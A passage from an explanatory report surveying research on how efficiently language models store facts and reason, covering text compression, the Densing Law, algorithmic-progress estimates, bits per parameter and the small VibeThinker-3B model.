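GLM-4-9B compresses the text slightly less well than the other two but gets the highest score. Its tokens hold 6% more text than Llama's, which saves computation, but subtracting 24 turns that 6% into a score 29% higher. Yuan and colleagues call the division into tokens the dominant factor. They also rely on the earlier correlation to use compression as their measure of intelligence, so the score adds no independent evidence about reasoning.

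Their measurements do show that better compression takes much more computation. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 uses 26 times as many operations per token as the 0.6-billion-parameter version, but needs only 23% fewer bits to encode text.

### What post-training does to compression

Post-training is a useful test because it changes the abilities of an existing model. Yuan and colleagues found that it makes models worse at compressing ordinary text, and that the decline is largest in the latest models, whose developers use more elaborate reinforcement learning.

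The clearest case is Seed-OSS-36B. Adding instruction data to its pretraining barely changed its score, but post-training lowered it from 0.176 to 0.160. By the formula above, the post-trained model needs about 3.2 bits per token, 22% more than the base model's 2.6. For comparison, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model needs 18% more bits than the 14-billion-parameter one. If compression determined reasoning ability, post-training should have seriously damaged the model's reasoning.

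Yet developers use post-training partly to improve reasoning, and it often works. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, caused low to moderate forgetting but moderate gains, particularly in mathematics. That study and the compression measurements are separate, so they don't show both changes in one model. But together they are good evidence that reasoning can improve while the compression of ordinary text gets worse.

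Some of the lost compression may not reflect lost knowledge. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme without changing their order. When Yuan and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for the Qwen3-8B base model, the text took about 10% more bits to encode, because each confident mistake adds many bits. A model that always chooses its most probable token would give the same answers at either setting. If post-training makes models overconfident about ordinary text, they could compress it worse and still know as much as before.

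Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards causes a similar narrowing. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that models trained this way increasingly produced solutions that were already probable under the base model, and became less likely to produce the base model's other solutions, including correct ones. These were solutions to mathematics problems, so the finding is only indirect evidence about ordinary text.

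How well a base model compresses text may still affect how well the finished model reasons. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that the Llama models that compressed text better were also better at mathematics after further training. If other model families show the same pattern, a base model's compression would remain a useful guide to how well it could reason after further training, even though that training makes it worse at compressing text.

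## How fast are models becoming more capable for their size?

The number of parameters an open model needs to reach a given benchmark score has fallen steadily since 2023. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimate that it halves about every three and a half months, a trend they call the Densing Law. This is fairly direct evidence that small models can do things that once required large ones. However, much of the gain probably comes from training small models for longer, and most estimates suggest that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen more slowly.

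### How to measure capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, rate each model against a family of reference models that share one design and one body of training text but differ in size. Let f(N) be the score a reference model with N parameters would get. The inverse function, f⁻¹(S), is then the number of parameters a reference model would need to score S. If a model has N parameters and scores S, its capability density is

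f⁻¹(S) / N

For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition.

The researchers estimated f in two steps because they could not measure it directly. Their reference models had only 5 million to 800 million parameters, and most models that small do no better than guessing on hard benchmarks.

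The first step goes from parameters to loss. The researchers trained six sizes of reference model on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and measured how well each predicted the answers to benchmark questions. Most benchmarks supply only a final answer, so GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning steps, which counted towards the loss. The researchers then fitted a formula much like Chinchilla's:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

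The second step predicts score from loss, using an S-shaped curve fitted to larger, well-trained models. The curve is flat near the score expected from guessing when loss is high, and near the maximum score when loss is low. A curve fitted to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

To find a model's density, the researchers work backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to a number of parameters. A reference model trained on more text would need fewer parameters to reach that loss, so they also have to choose a value for D, the number of training tokens, which they set at 1 trillion.

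### The trend

Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, BBH for logic, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for coding. Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both much more recent, reached about 3. The researchers fitted a line to the models with the highest density at each date:

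ln(highest density) = A × t + B

where t is the number of days since the first Llama. They found that A was about 0.007, which means that the highest density doubles every 3.3 months, or grows about 12-fold a year. (The more precise value of 0.0073 gives a doubling every 95 days, or about 14-fold a year.)

For example, in February 2024 MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B with 35% of the parameters, four months after Mistral-7B came out. The fitted line predicts that a model released four months later would need about 40% of the parameters.

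Xiao and colleagues credit the gains mostly to larger and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, with more careful cleaning. Shrinking finished models did not produce the gains, since it usually lowered the models' density. They found that density on MMLU doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and suggest that it rose faster afterward because of greater investment and good open models that more researchers could build on.

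The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and finds a doubling every 3.5 months, or about 11-fold growth a year, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. The trend therefore held up fairly well when the team added newer models.

The trend since April 2025 is less clear. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) accepts the law for reasoning and gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But a tenfold reduction in size over three years means that capability per parameter doubled only about every 11 months. At the published rate, a model with 56 million parameters should be able to match the 2023 model. Li's example is an illustration, not a new estimate of the trend, but it suggests that the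 law becomes implausible when extended over several years.

### How much is longer training?

Developers can raise a model's density by training it on more text. By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 82 billion parameters to match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. The smaller model would have a density of about 10, even though its design and the quality of its data were no better. Training it would take about 50% more computation than training the larger model.

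Longer training can't explain the whole trend. The first Llama was trained on more text than the 1 trillion tokens assumed for the reference models, yet its density was below 0.1. The reference models were trained on the much newer MiniCPM-3 data, so better data and training methods probably account for most of the gap between them and Llama.

Evidence on newer models also suggests that longer training matters a great deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for thousands of post-trained open models. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining computation. It then checked whether limits estimated from older models held for newer ones.

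On four benchmarks covering logic, science questions, multi-step reasoning and broad knowledge, the limits barely moved. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the old limits. The same pattern appeared in about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 0.15 at the start of their data to 0.52 at the end. Yet MMLU-Pro is one of the four benchmarks on which attainable scores hardly changed for a given amount of computation. The simplest explanation is that developers used much more computation on models of the same size. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 13-billion-parameter estimates cover a longer period than the tests at fixed computation.

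Even in mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found most of the improvement among models with large training budgets and little sign of it at small budgets. A model with few parameters can still have a large training budget if its developers train it on enough text.

### Other ways the trend could mislead

The choice of reference model affects the measured doubling time mainly through the exponent α. If a better recipe made every reference model three times as efficient, all densities would fall to a third, but the doubling time would stay the same. The effective size f⁻¹(S) depends on the loss raised to the power −1/α, so for models of a given size, the doubling time is roughly proportional to α. If the true exponent were twice the fitted one, density would take about twice as long to double. Xiao and colleagues estimated α from models with fewer than a billion parameters and applied it to models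 hundreds of times larger, so an error in α is a real concern.

A small α also magnifies errors in the scores. With Chinchilla's value of 0.34, reducing the size-dependent part of the loss by 10% raises the effective size by 36%. In extreme cases the method breaks down. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a lower loss than any model trained on 1 trillion tokens could reach, whatever its size, so its density would be infinite. The Tsinghua fit uses different text and gives finite values, but if the reference models were trained on few tokens, measured density can still grow very quickly as a model's loss nears the lowest they could reach at any size.

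Benchmark contamination, where test questions or close copies appear in the training data, is another possible source of error. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models, but acknowledge that many developers add similar data during pretraining. They also preferred developers' self-reported scores. Contamination would make the trend look steeper if it grew over time, while a constant amount would raise all densities without changing the trend.

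Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination with the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They checked whether models released after the questions became public did better on them than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring, but the test can't detect contamination with the older questions, which were public before any of the models came out.

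The law also tracks the highest density at each date rather than the average. The highest density tends to rise as more models are released, even if nothing else improves, because more attempts produce more unusually good results. Since a record can only go up, a smooth upward trend in the records is weaker evidence of improvement than the same trend across all models would be.

Finally, a single density figure mixes abilities that may improve at very different rates. The attainable MMLU-Pro score for 13-billion-parameter models rose to 0.52, while their attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 0.03 to 0.94. Li found no significant change over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. The Densing Law's five benchmarks lean towards logic, mathematics and code, so benchmarks that tested more factual knowledge would probably give a slower trend.

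### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

Density measures parameter efficiency. Other researchers have estimated how quickly training efficiency improves, which can happen at a very different rate. For example, if a developer matches last year's model with a twelfth of the parameters but twelve times as many training tokens, density rises 12-fold while training efficiency does not change.

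Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started with the Chinchilla formula and allowed each parameter and each training token to count for more as the years passed:

effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

with a similar term for tokens. They chose the growth rates that best fitted the data and found that the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7-fold a year, or between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

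This improvement combines gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency. In the model pairs the researchers compared, data efficiency contributed several times as much as parameter efficiency. Their estimated rate of improvement for parameters alone is therefore much slower than the Densing Law's, though it covers an earlier period and is based on loss instead of benchmark scores. They could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

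Ho and colleagues also warn against extrapolating the trend. Their rate implies that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. They found no compelling evidence that developers could combine all the modern methods to make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They undid improvements to a small modern transformer, such as its optimizer and its method of encoding word order, one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the individual gains suggested a 21.7-fold total gain over an LSTM, the type of network common before transformers. The measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements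 overlapped.

The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Source of improvement | Gain at 2023 budgets |
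|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352-fold |
| Balancing parameters and data by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All three together | About 3,360-fold |

This comes to about 2.1-fold a year. The total depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and it leaves out improvements in data. The finding that some gains grow with scale means that part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may come from larger compute budgets. At small budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade.

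The rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress under that comparison is zero.

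### Why the estimates disagree

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In a newer analysis, Ho and other researchers estimated that training efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for catch-up progress, the rate at which the computing power needed to match an existing model's capability falls.

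| Estimate | What becomes smaller | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters needed for a benchmark score | About 12-fold |
| Tsinghua University, published version | Parameters needed for a benchmark score | About 11-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training computation needed for a given loss | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training computation needed for a given loss | 2.1-fold |
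| Ho and others, December 2025 | Training computation needed for a given capability | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Training computation needed to catch up | 16- to 60-fold |

These figures are less contradictory than they appear. The Densing Law leaves out the compute used for longer training, which the other estimates include. Benchmark scores can also improve faster than loss on ordinary text, because developers can choose training data that suits the benchmarks, as DeepSeek did with its specialised mathematics model.

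Catching up is also easier than going first. The first developer to reach a capability has to find a method that works, while later ones can copy published techniques, avoid failed approaches and train on the outputs of stronger models. Fast catch-up therefore doesn't mean the leading models are improving at the same rate.

The best-supported estimate is that general training methods alone improved about 2- to 3-fold a year up to 2023. That may be too low for more recent years, since it leaves out post-training and the newest reinforcement learning methods. The current rate is very uncertain, with the later estimate ranging from 1 to 50.

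### The falling price of a fixed capability

Prices have fallen faster than the Densing Law predicts. Xiao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024, a better model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, cost $0.075, about 267 times less. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a similar figure from Stanford's AI Index 2025, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance on MMLU fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024.

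If density doubled every 3.3 months over those 20 months, it would have risen about 67-fold, leaving a further 4-fold reduction in price to explain. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to better software for running models, which uses memory more efficiently and skips unnecessary calculations. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers probably helped too. Prices include a profit margin, or sometimes a loss, so they are only a rough guide to the computation used. *Continued AI Scaling* also treats the cost of using a model separately from the efficiency of training algorithms.

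Whether capability itself has become this much cheaper is disputed, because users pay for whole answers and newer models often write much longer ones. If every attempt has the same chance of success and users can tell when one has failed, the average cost of completing a task is

price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose an older model costs $20 per million tokens and writes 500 tokens per attempt, while a newer one costs $2 per million and writes 10,000. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but each attempt now costs 2 cents instead of 1. If the older model succeeds 20% of the time and the newer one 80%, the cost per completed task falls by half, from 5 cents to 2.5. If both succeeded 80% of the time, the newer model would cost more per completed task.

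The 267-fold fall is a reasonable guide for tasks like MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which models can answer briefly, but a poor one for problems that need a long chain of thought. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would, but at a substantially higher cost per answer.

The Densing Law has the same limitation, since it counts a model's parameters but ignores how many tokens the model generates. Xiao and colleagues propose a version based on the computation used to produce an answer, which would not count savings that a small model loses by generating more tokens.

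## Do facts and reasoning need different amounts of model capacity?

Models of a given size have become much better at mathematics and logic since 2023, but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts. A natural explanation is that each fact takes up a fixed amount of space in the weights, while developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning into the same space. Good evidence supports the claim about facts. The claim about reasoning is less certain, because few experiments measure how much capacity reasoning needs, and one that does produced a surprisingly high figure.

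### How many bits a parameter can store

The amount of information in real facts is hard to measure, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented ones in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A birth date, chosen from 67,200 possibilities, carries about 16 bits of information, and a university, chosen from 300, carries about 8. Each person's attributes carry about 47 bits in total.

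The researchers trained models on these biographies. They used how well each model predicted the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's attributes took up about 24 parameters. Facts stored this way are more useful than text memorized word for word, since a model can draw on them to answer questions about the people.

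At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, though their estimate depends on a guess about how much knowledge 20 billion words contain.

The 2-bit figure also depends on favourable conditions. Each fact has to appear about 1,000 times during training, though not always in the same words. The table gives the capacity under other conditions, with some figures calculated from the paper's ratios.

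| Condition | Bits of useful fact per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, then quantized to 8 bits per parameter | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, then quantized to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | About 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven times as much junk text | About 0.05 |

The mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time but lost less than a quarter of its capacity, so the facts must have been spread across all the experts.

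Junk text did far more damage, causing a 20-fold loss. The loss fell to 2-fold when the researchers put a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address shows that a page comes from Wikipedia. Developers can therefore improve factual recall by choosing and labelling data well, even if the maximum capacity stays the same.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. The amount memorised is the number of bits in the sequences minus the number needed to encode them using the model. If the sequences contain 30 million bits and the model can encode them in 5 million, it has memorised 25 million.

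The researchers trained each model on more and more random data until the amount it memorized stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was wasted.

The two figures differ partly because continuing a random sequence is a different task from learning a fact from many differently worded sentences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of when networks switch from memorising to generalising, followed a similar procedure with random labels and found a much lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, in its own family of small transformers. It notes that these are amounts the networks achieved, not upper limits for the design. The 2-bit figure is therefore a reasonable rule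 of thumb for facts but not a universal constant.

All three figures are far below the 16 bits that a parameter usually occupies. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could store about 17.5 gigabytes of facts, or less than 0.01 bits per training token.

### What happens when the memory is full

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. Models memorised datasets that were small enough to fit within their capacity. When a dataset exceeded that capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and relied more on patterns that also helped it predict new text.

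This is direct evidence that a model too small to memorise its training text must learn something else. Full-sized language models are far beyond the point where the switch happens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text would fill nearly 5 terabytes even after compression at Chinchilla's rate, more than a thousand times as much.

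However, the "something else" isn't necessarily reasoning. The researchers separated memorisation from generalisation by comparing each model with a larger one trained on much more text. Anything the larger model could predict equally well counted as generalisation, including grammar and well-known facts.

### Recall of obscure facts

Li tested whether real models have the same limits. He assembled 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as when a minor museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. A founding year that could be anything from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits to specify, and a model that hasn't stored those bits has to guess.

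Li used six models, from one with 500 million parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. Li assigned each question to the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, and put questions that none of the six could answer in the seventh tier.

He then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation. This is compatible with storage growing in direct proportion to size. A model ten times larger can hold roughly ten times as many facts, but the smaller model already holds the most frequently mentioned ones, so the additional facts are rarer. They add about one more tier, or 14.3 points, to the score.

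To see whether models had become more efficient at storing facts, Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The Densing Law would predict a rise of 1.29 points a month, because facts per parameter would double every 3.5 months, and doubling a model's size added about 4.5 points in this sample.

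That rules out anything like the Densing Law for obscure facts, but not slower progress. The 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.0033 a month, a rate at which factual density would double about every 14 months.

Some newer models may also know more than their scores suggest, because a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. Both models are closed, so they don't affect the time trend, but if open models have also become more cautious, the trend may hide some real improvement.

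### Errors in the first version

In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found serious problems in the first version of the study by rerunning its code. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, so a model's score on a tier could fall below zero. Contrary to the paper's description, the code replaced negative scores with zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, usually because several people or places had the same name.

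These errors mattered most for one of the study's main purposes, estimating the sizes of closed models from how much they know. Correcting both reduced the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a very wide margin of error. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days and had known it was premature when he posted it.

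His revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, excludes 89 flawed questions from the scoring, and gives ranges for the parameter counts of closed models. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to be very useful.

The flat time trend has held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways of scoring and grouping the models, and the trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero in every case. They also point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so the result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

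### Where the claim about reasoning comes from

Li concludes that reasoning compresses and facts do not, but his own questions test only facts. His evidence about reasoning comes from the Densing Law and from scores that developers published for their own models. The table shows how quickly these scores rose for open models of a given size.

| Benchmark | Number of models | Percentage points gained per month |
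|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |

Scores rose faster on the tests that require more reasoning, as would be expected if developers have learned to fit more reasoning into each parameter. But developers have also trained newer models for longer and taught many of them to write a long chain of thought, and either change could explain the faster rise. A long chain of thought can improve answers to science questions without storing anything more in the weights.

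Extra thinking helps much less with facts. In 30 comparisons between models with and without a thinking mode, Li found that thinking raised scores on his questions by only 2.3 points on average, with no benefit in the most obscure tier. A model can often solve a physics problem by generating more tokens, but it can't deduce when a particular museum opened. The difference in the table may therefore arise partly because tokens can replace parameters in reasoning but not in recall.

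### More parameters or more data?

A fairer comparison would give facts and reasoning the same training computation. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using code to stand in for reasoning. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine computation budgets. The smallest budget, for example, could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 300 million parameters on 3.3 billion.

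For each budget, the researchers estimated which model size best predicted the answers to factual questions and which best predicted code. Larger models were better for factual questions, while more data was better for code. The researchers found this pattern in one group of test datasets, and it held in a second group they had set aside to check it.

The training text contained nearly three times as much factual material as code, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore varied the proportions, using the smallest budget. Adding more of either kind of text increased the size of the best model for that kind of task. But at equal proportions, the best model for factual questions was still larger than the best one for code. The researchers suggest this is because facts are harder to compress.

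This is good evidence that different abilities use parameters differently, but weaker evidence about reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose code because reasoning is hard to define, and predicting code also takes factual knowledge, such as the names of functions in a software library. They also measured how well models predicted the correct answers, not whether the models could write working programs.

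The results show that a developer who cares mainly about code should choose a somewhat smaller model and train it on more text, but they don't show that a small model is enough. The best size for code still grows as more code becomes available, so plentiful reasoning data could make larger models more worthwhile.

### What larger models gain from thinking

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to separate the two abilities in trained models. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions twice, first immediately and then after writing out their reasoning. They used the accuracy of the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the improvement in the second answers as a measure of reasoning.

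The table gives some of their results on MMLU. The last two columns show how often thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

| Model | Immediate accuracy | Accuracy after thinking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 40.0% | 17.3% |
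| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |

Accuracy on immediate answers rose by 46 points from the smallest Llama model to the largest. The gain from thinking rose from almost nothing to 5.4 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, then fell to 1.3 points in the largest. Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, and that larger models benefit from thinking mainly because they are less likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

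The small models wrote about as many tokens as the large ones, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain their failures. Much of their reasoning seems to have been close to guesswork. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that picked again at random would correct 25% of its mistakes, and the smallest Llama corrected only 29.4%.

But the study probably underestimates how much size helps reasoning. The largest Llama got only 19% of the questions wrong at first, and these were presumably the hardest, so thinking had little room to improve its score.

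The results for the two 32-billion-parameter models suggest that training can matter more than size. QwQ, which was trained specifically to reason, corrected 55% of its mistakes, compared with 34% for the ordinary Qwen model. The subject also matters, since on average thinking raised scores by 19 points in mathematics but lowered them by 3 points in political science. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which did worse overall after thinking, gained 22 points in mathematics. A very small model can therefore benefit from working through a problem, at least when the problem depends more on calculation than on knowledge.

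More fundamentally, immediate answers can depend on reasoning as well as knowledge, because a model can combine several facts inside the network before it writes its first word. If larger models are better at this, part of the 46-point improvement is an improvement in reasoning.

### Reasoning without writing anything down

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this silent kind of reasoning directly in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two entities, such as "A is the father of B". Some of these facts follow from others. If A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C.

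The researchers left some of these deducible links out of the training data and tested whether the models could fill them in by choosing from ten options. Nobody told the models the rules, and they had to answer without a chain of thought. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced all the names with random numbers so the models couldn't get hints from the words.

For each graph, performance leveled off at a certain model size. Larger models could match that performance, but they got worse if trained for too long. So for a fixed set of facts and rules, adding parameters eventually stops helping with this kind of reasoning.

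At first sight, that supports the idea of a compact reasoner. However, the smallest sufficient model was larger for more complex graphs. The researchers measured complexity with what they call graph search entropy. Imagine wandering from entity to entity along the links, by a route that is as unpredictable as possible. The graph search entropy is

number of entities × (average bits to specify the next entity + average bits to specify the type of link)

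Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each with links to eight others, and the links are divided evenly among four types. Specifying one of eight entities takes 3 bits and specifying one of four types takes 2 bits, for a total of 5 bits per entity, or 50,000 bits for the whole graph.

In the experiments, each additional bit of search entropy required about 124 more parameters, so a parameter supports at most about 0.008 bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, a parameter can store 2 bits of fact, about 250 times as much.

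The two kinds of bit measure different things. Storage bits measure the length of a complete list of the facts. Search entropy depends on how many directions there are to explore from each entity, and it can be much smaller than the length of the list. It therefore doesn't follow that reasoning about a fact takes 250 times as much room as storing it.

The example graph has 80,000 links. Each takes about 15 bits to write down, 13 to identify the target among 10,000 entities and 2 to give the type of link. The full list is about 1.2 million bits and would fit in roughly 600,000 parameters. Reasoning over the same graph, with its 50,000 bits of search entropy, would take about 6.2 million parameters. The ratio for this graph would be about 10, not 250. This is only an illustration, since it applies rates from two separate experiments to a graph that nobody has tested, and other graphs would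 give other ratios.

Even a tenfold difference counts against the view that facts use most of a model's capacity and reasoning uses little. If that view were right in this setting, a model just large enough to store the graph should need only a few more parameters to reason about it.

The experiment suggests why it needs so many more. Adding more rules had little effect on the best model size, while adding more entities, facts or types of link increased it. So the rules may take few parameters to store. Most of the parameters seem to go to holding the facts in a form that lets the network find and combine several at once. If so, a model could have a compact set of reasoning methods and still need many parameters to apply them to what it has memorised.

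The figure of 0.008 bits is somewhat uncertain, because search entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in the best model size and the researchers could only locate that size approximately, after 10,000 training steps. But the fitted line also came close to predicting the best size for a graph of about 310,000 real facts from the Freebase database. Wang and colleagues expect models trained on ordinary language to need fewer parameters than their formula implies, because words, unlike random numbers, contain clues about which entities are similar.

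The ban on writing out intermediate steps probably matters even more. A model that could first write "A is the father of B" and then "B is the father of C" would have to recall only one fact at a time. It might need far fewer parameters, though it would generate more tokens. If it could also look the facts up, it might need even fewer parameters.

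## Can a small model reason well without broad knowledge?

In June 2026, researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released a model with 3 billion parameters that did about as well on some hard mathematics contests as models more than 200 times its size. It did much worse than those models on graduate-level science questions. The mathematics results are the best evidence so far that a small model can reason well, but they don't show that it can do so without broad knowledge, partly because the model went through ordinary pretraining and then learned from solutions that larger models wrote.

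### Karpathy's proposal

Karpathy's case for a reasoning core, which he calls a "cognitive core", starts from a comparison with people. He told Patel that a language model can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after a single reading. He thinks our poor memory is an advantage because it forces us to look for general patterns. Models can rely on so much memorised text that it probably distracts them, and this may be why AI agents do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

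He guessed that a very good core would need about a billion parameters, when the leading models had around a trillion. He thinks models have to be so large because their training text is so bad. A random document from a pretraining dataset is more likely to be junk, such as a list of stock ticker symbols, than a newspaper article, and models use most of their capacity to memorise such material. He would use intelligent models to pick out the parts of the data that teach thinking. He expects developers would then train the core on a better model's outputs, not directly on the improved data.

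Patel thought a billion parameters sounded like too many. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already outperforms the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion parameters, and he suggested that the trend could continue down to tens of millions. Karpathy had no firm argument for his figure, only a feeling that anything interesting should take at least a billion parameters. He wanted to keep some knowledge in the model because it couldn't reason internally if it had to look everything up. He would keep a basic curriculum and drop the obscure facts. This makes his proposal more plausible but harder to test, since he didn't specify what that curriculum would include.

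The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described building a small model that reasons well without broad knowledge as one of the company's goals.

### VibeThinker-3B

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe the Sina Weibo model. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model that Alibaba had already pretrained, and put all their effort into post-training:

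1. They collected mathematics problems with reliable answers and programming problems with working tests, and rewrote them to produce many more. Stronger "teacher" models wrote several solutions to each problem. The researchers discarded the solutions that failed their checks and trained VibeThinker on the rest.
2. They continued the training on hard problems only. These were problems that their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three-quarters of the time, with solutions at least 5,000 tokens long.
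3. They applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to mathematics, then code, then science. Problems that the model solved about half the time got the most weight, because a model learns little from a problem it always or never solves.
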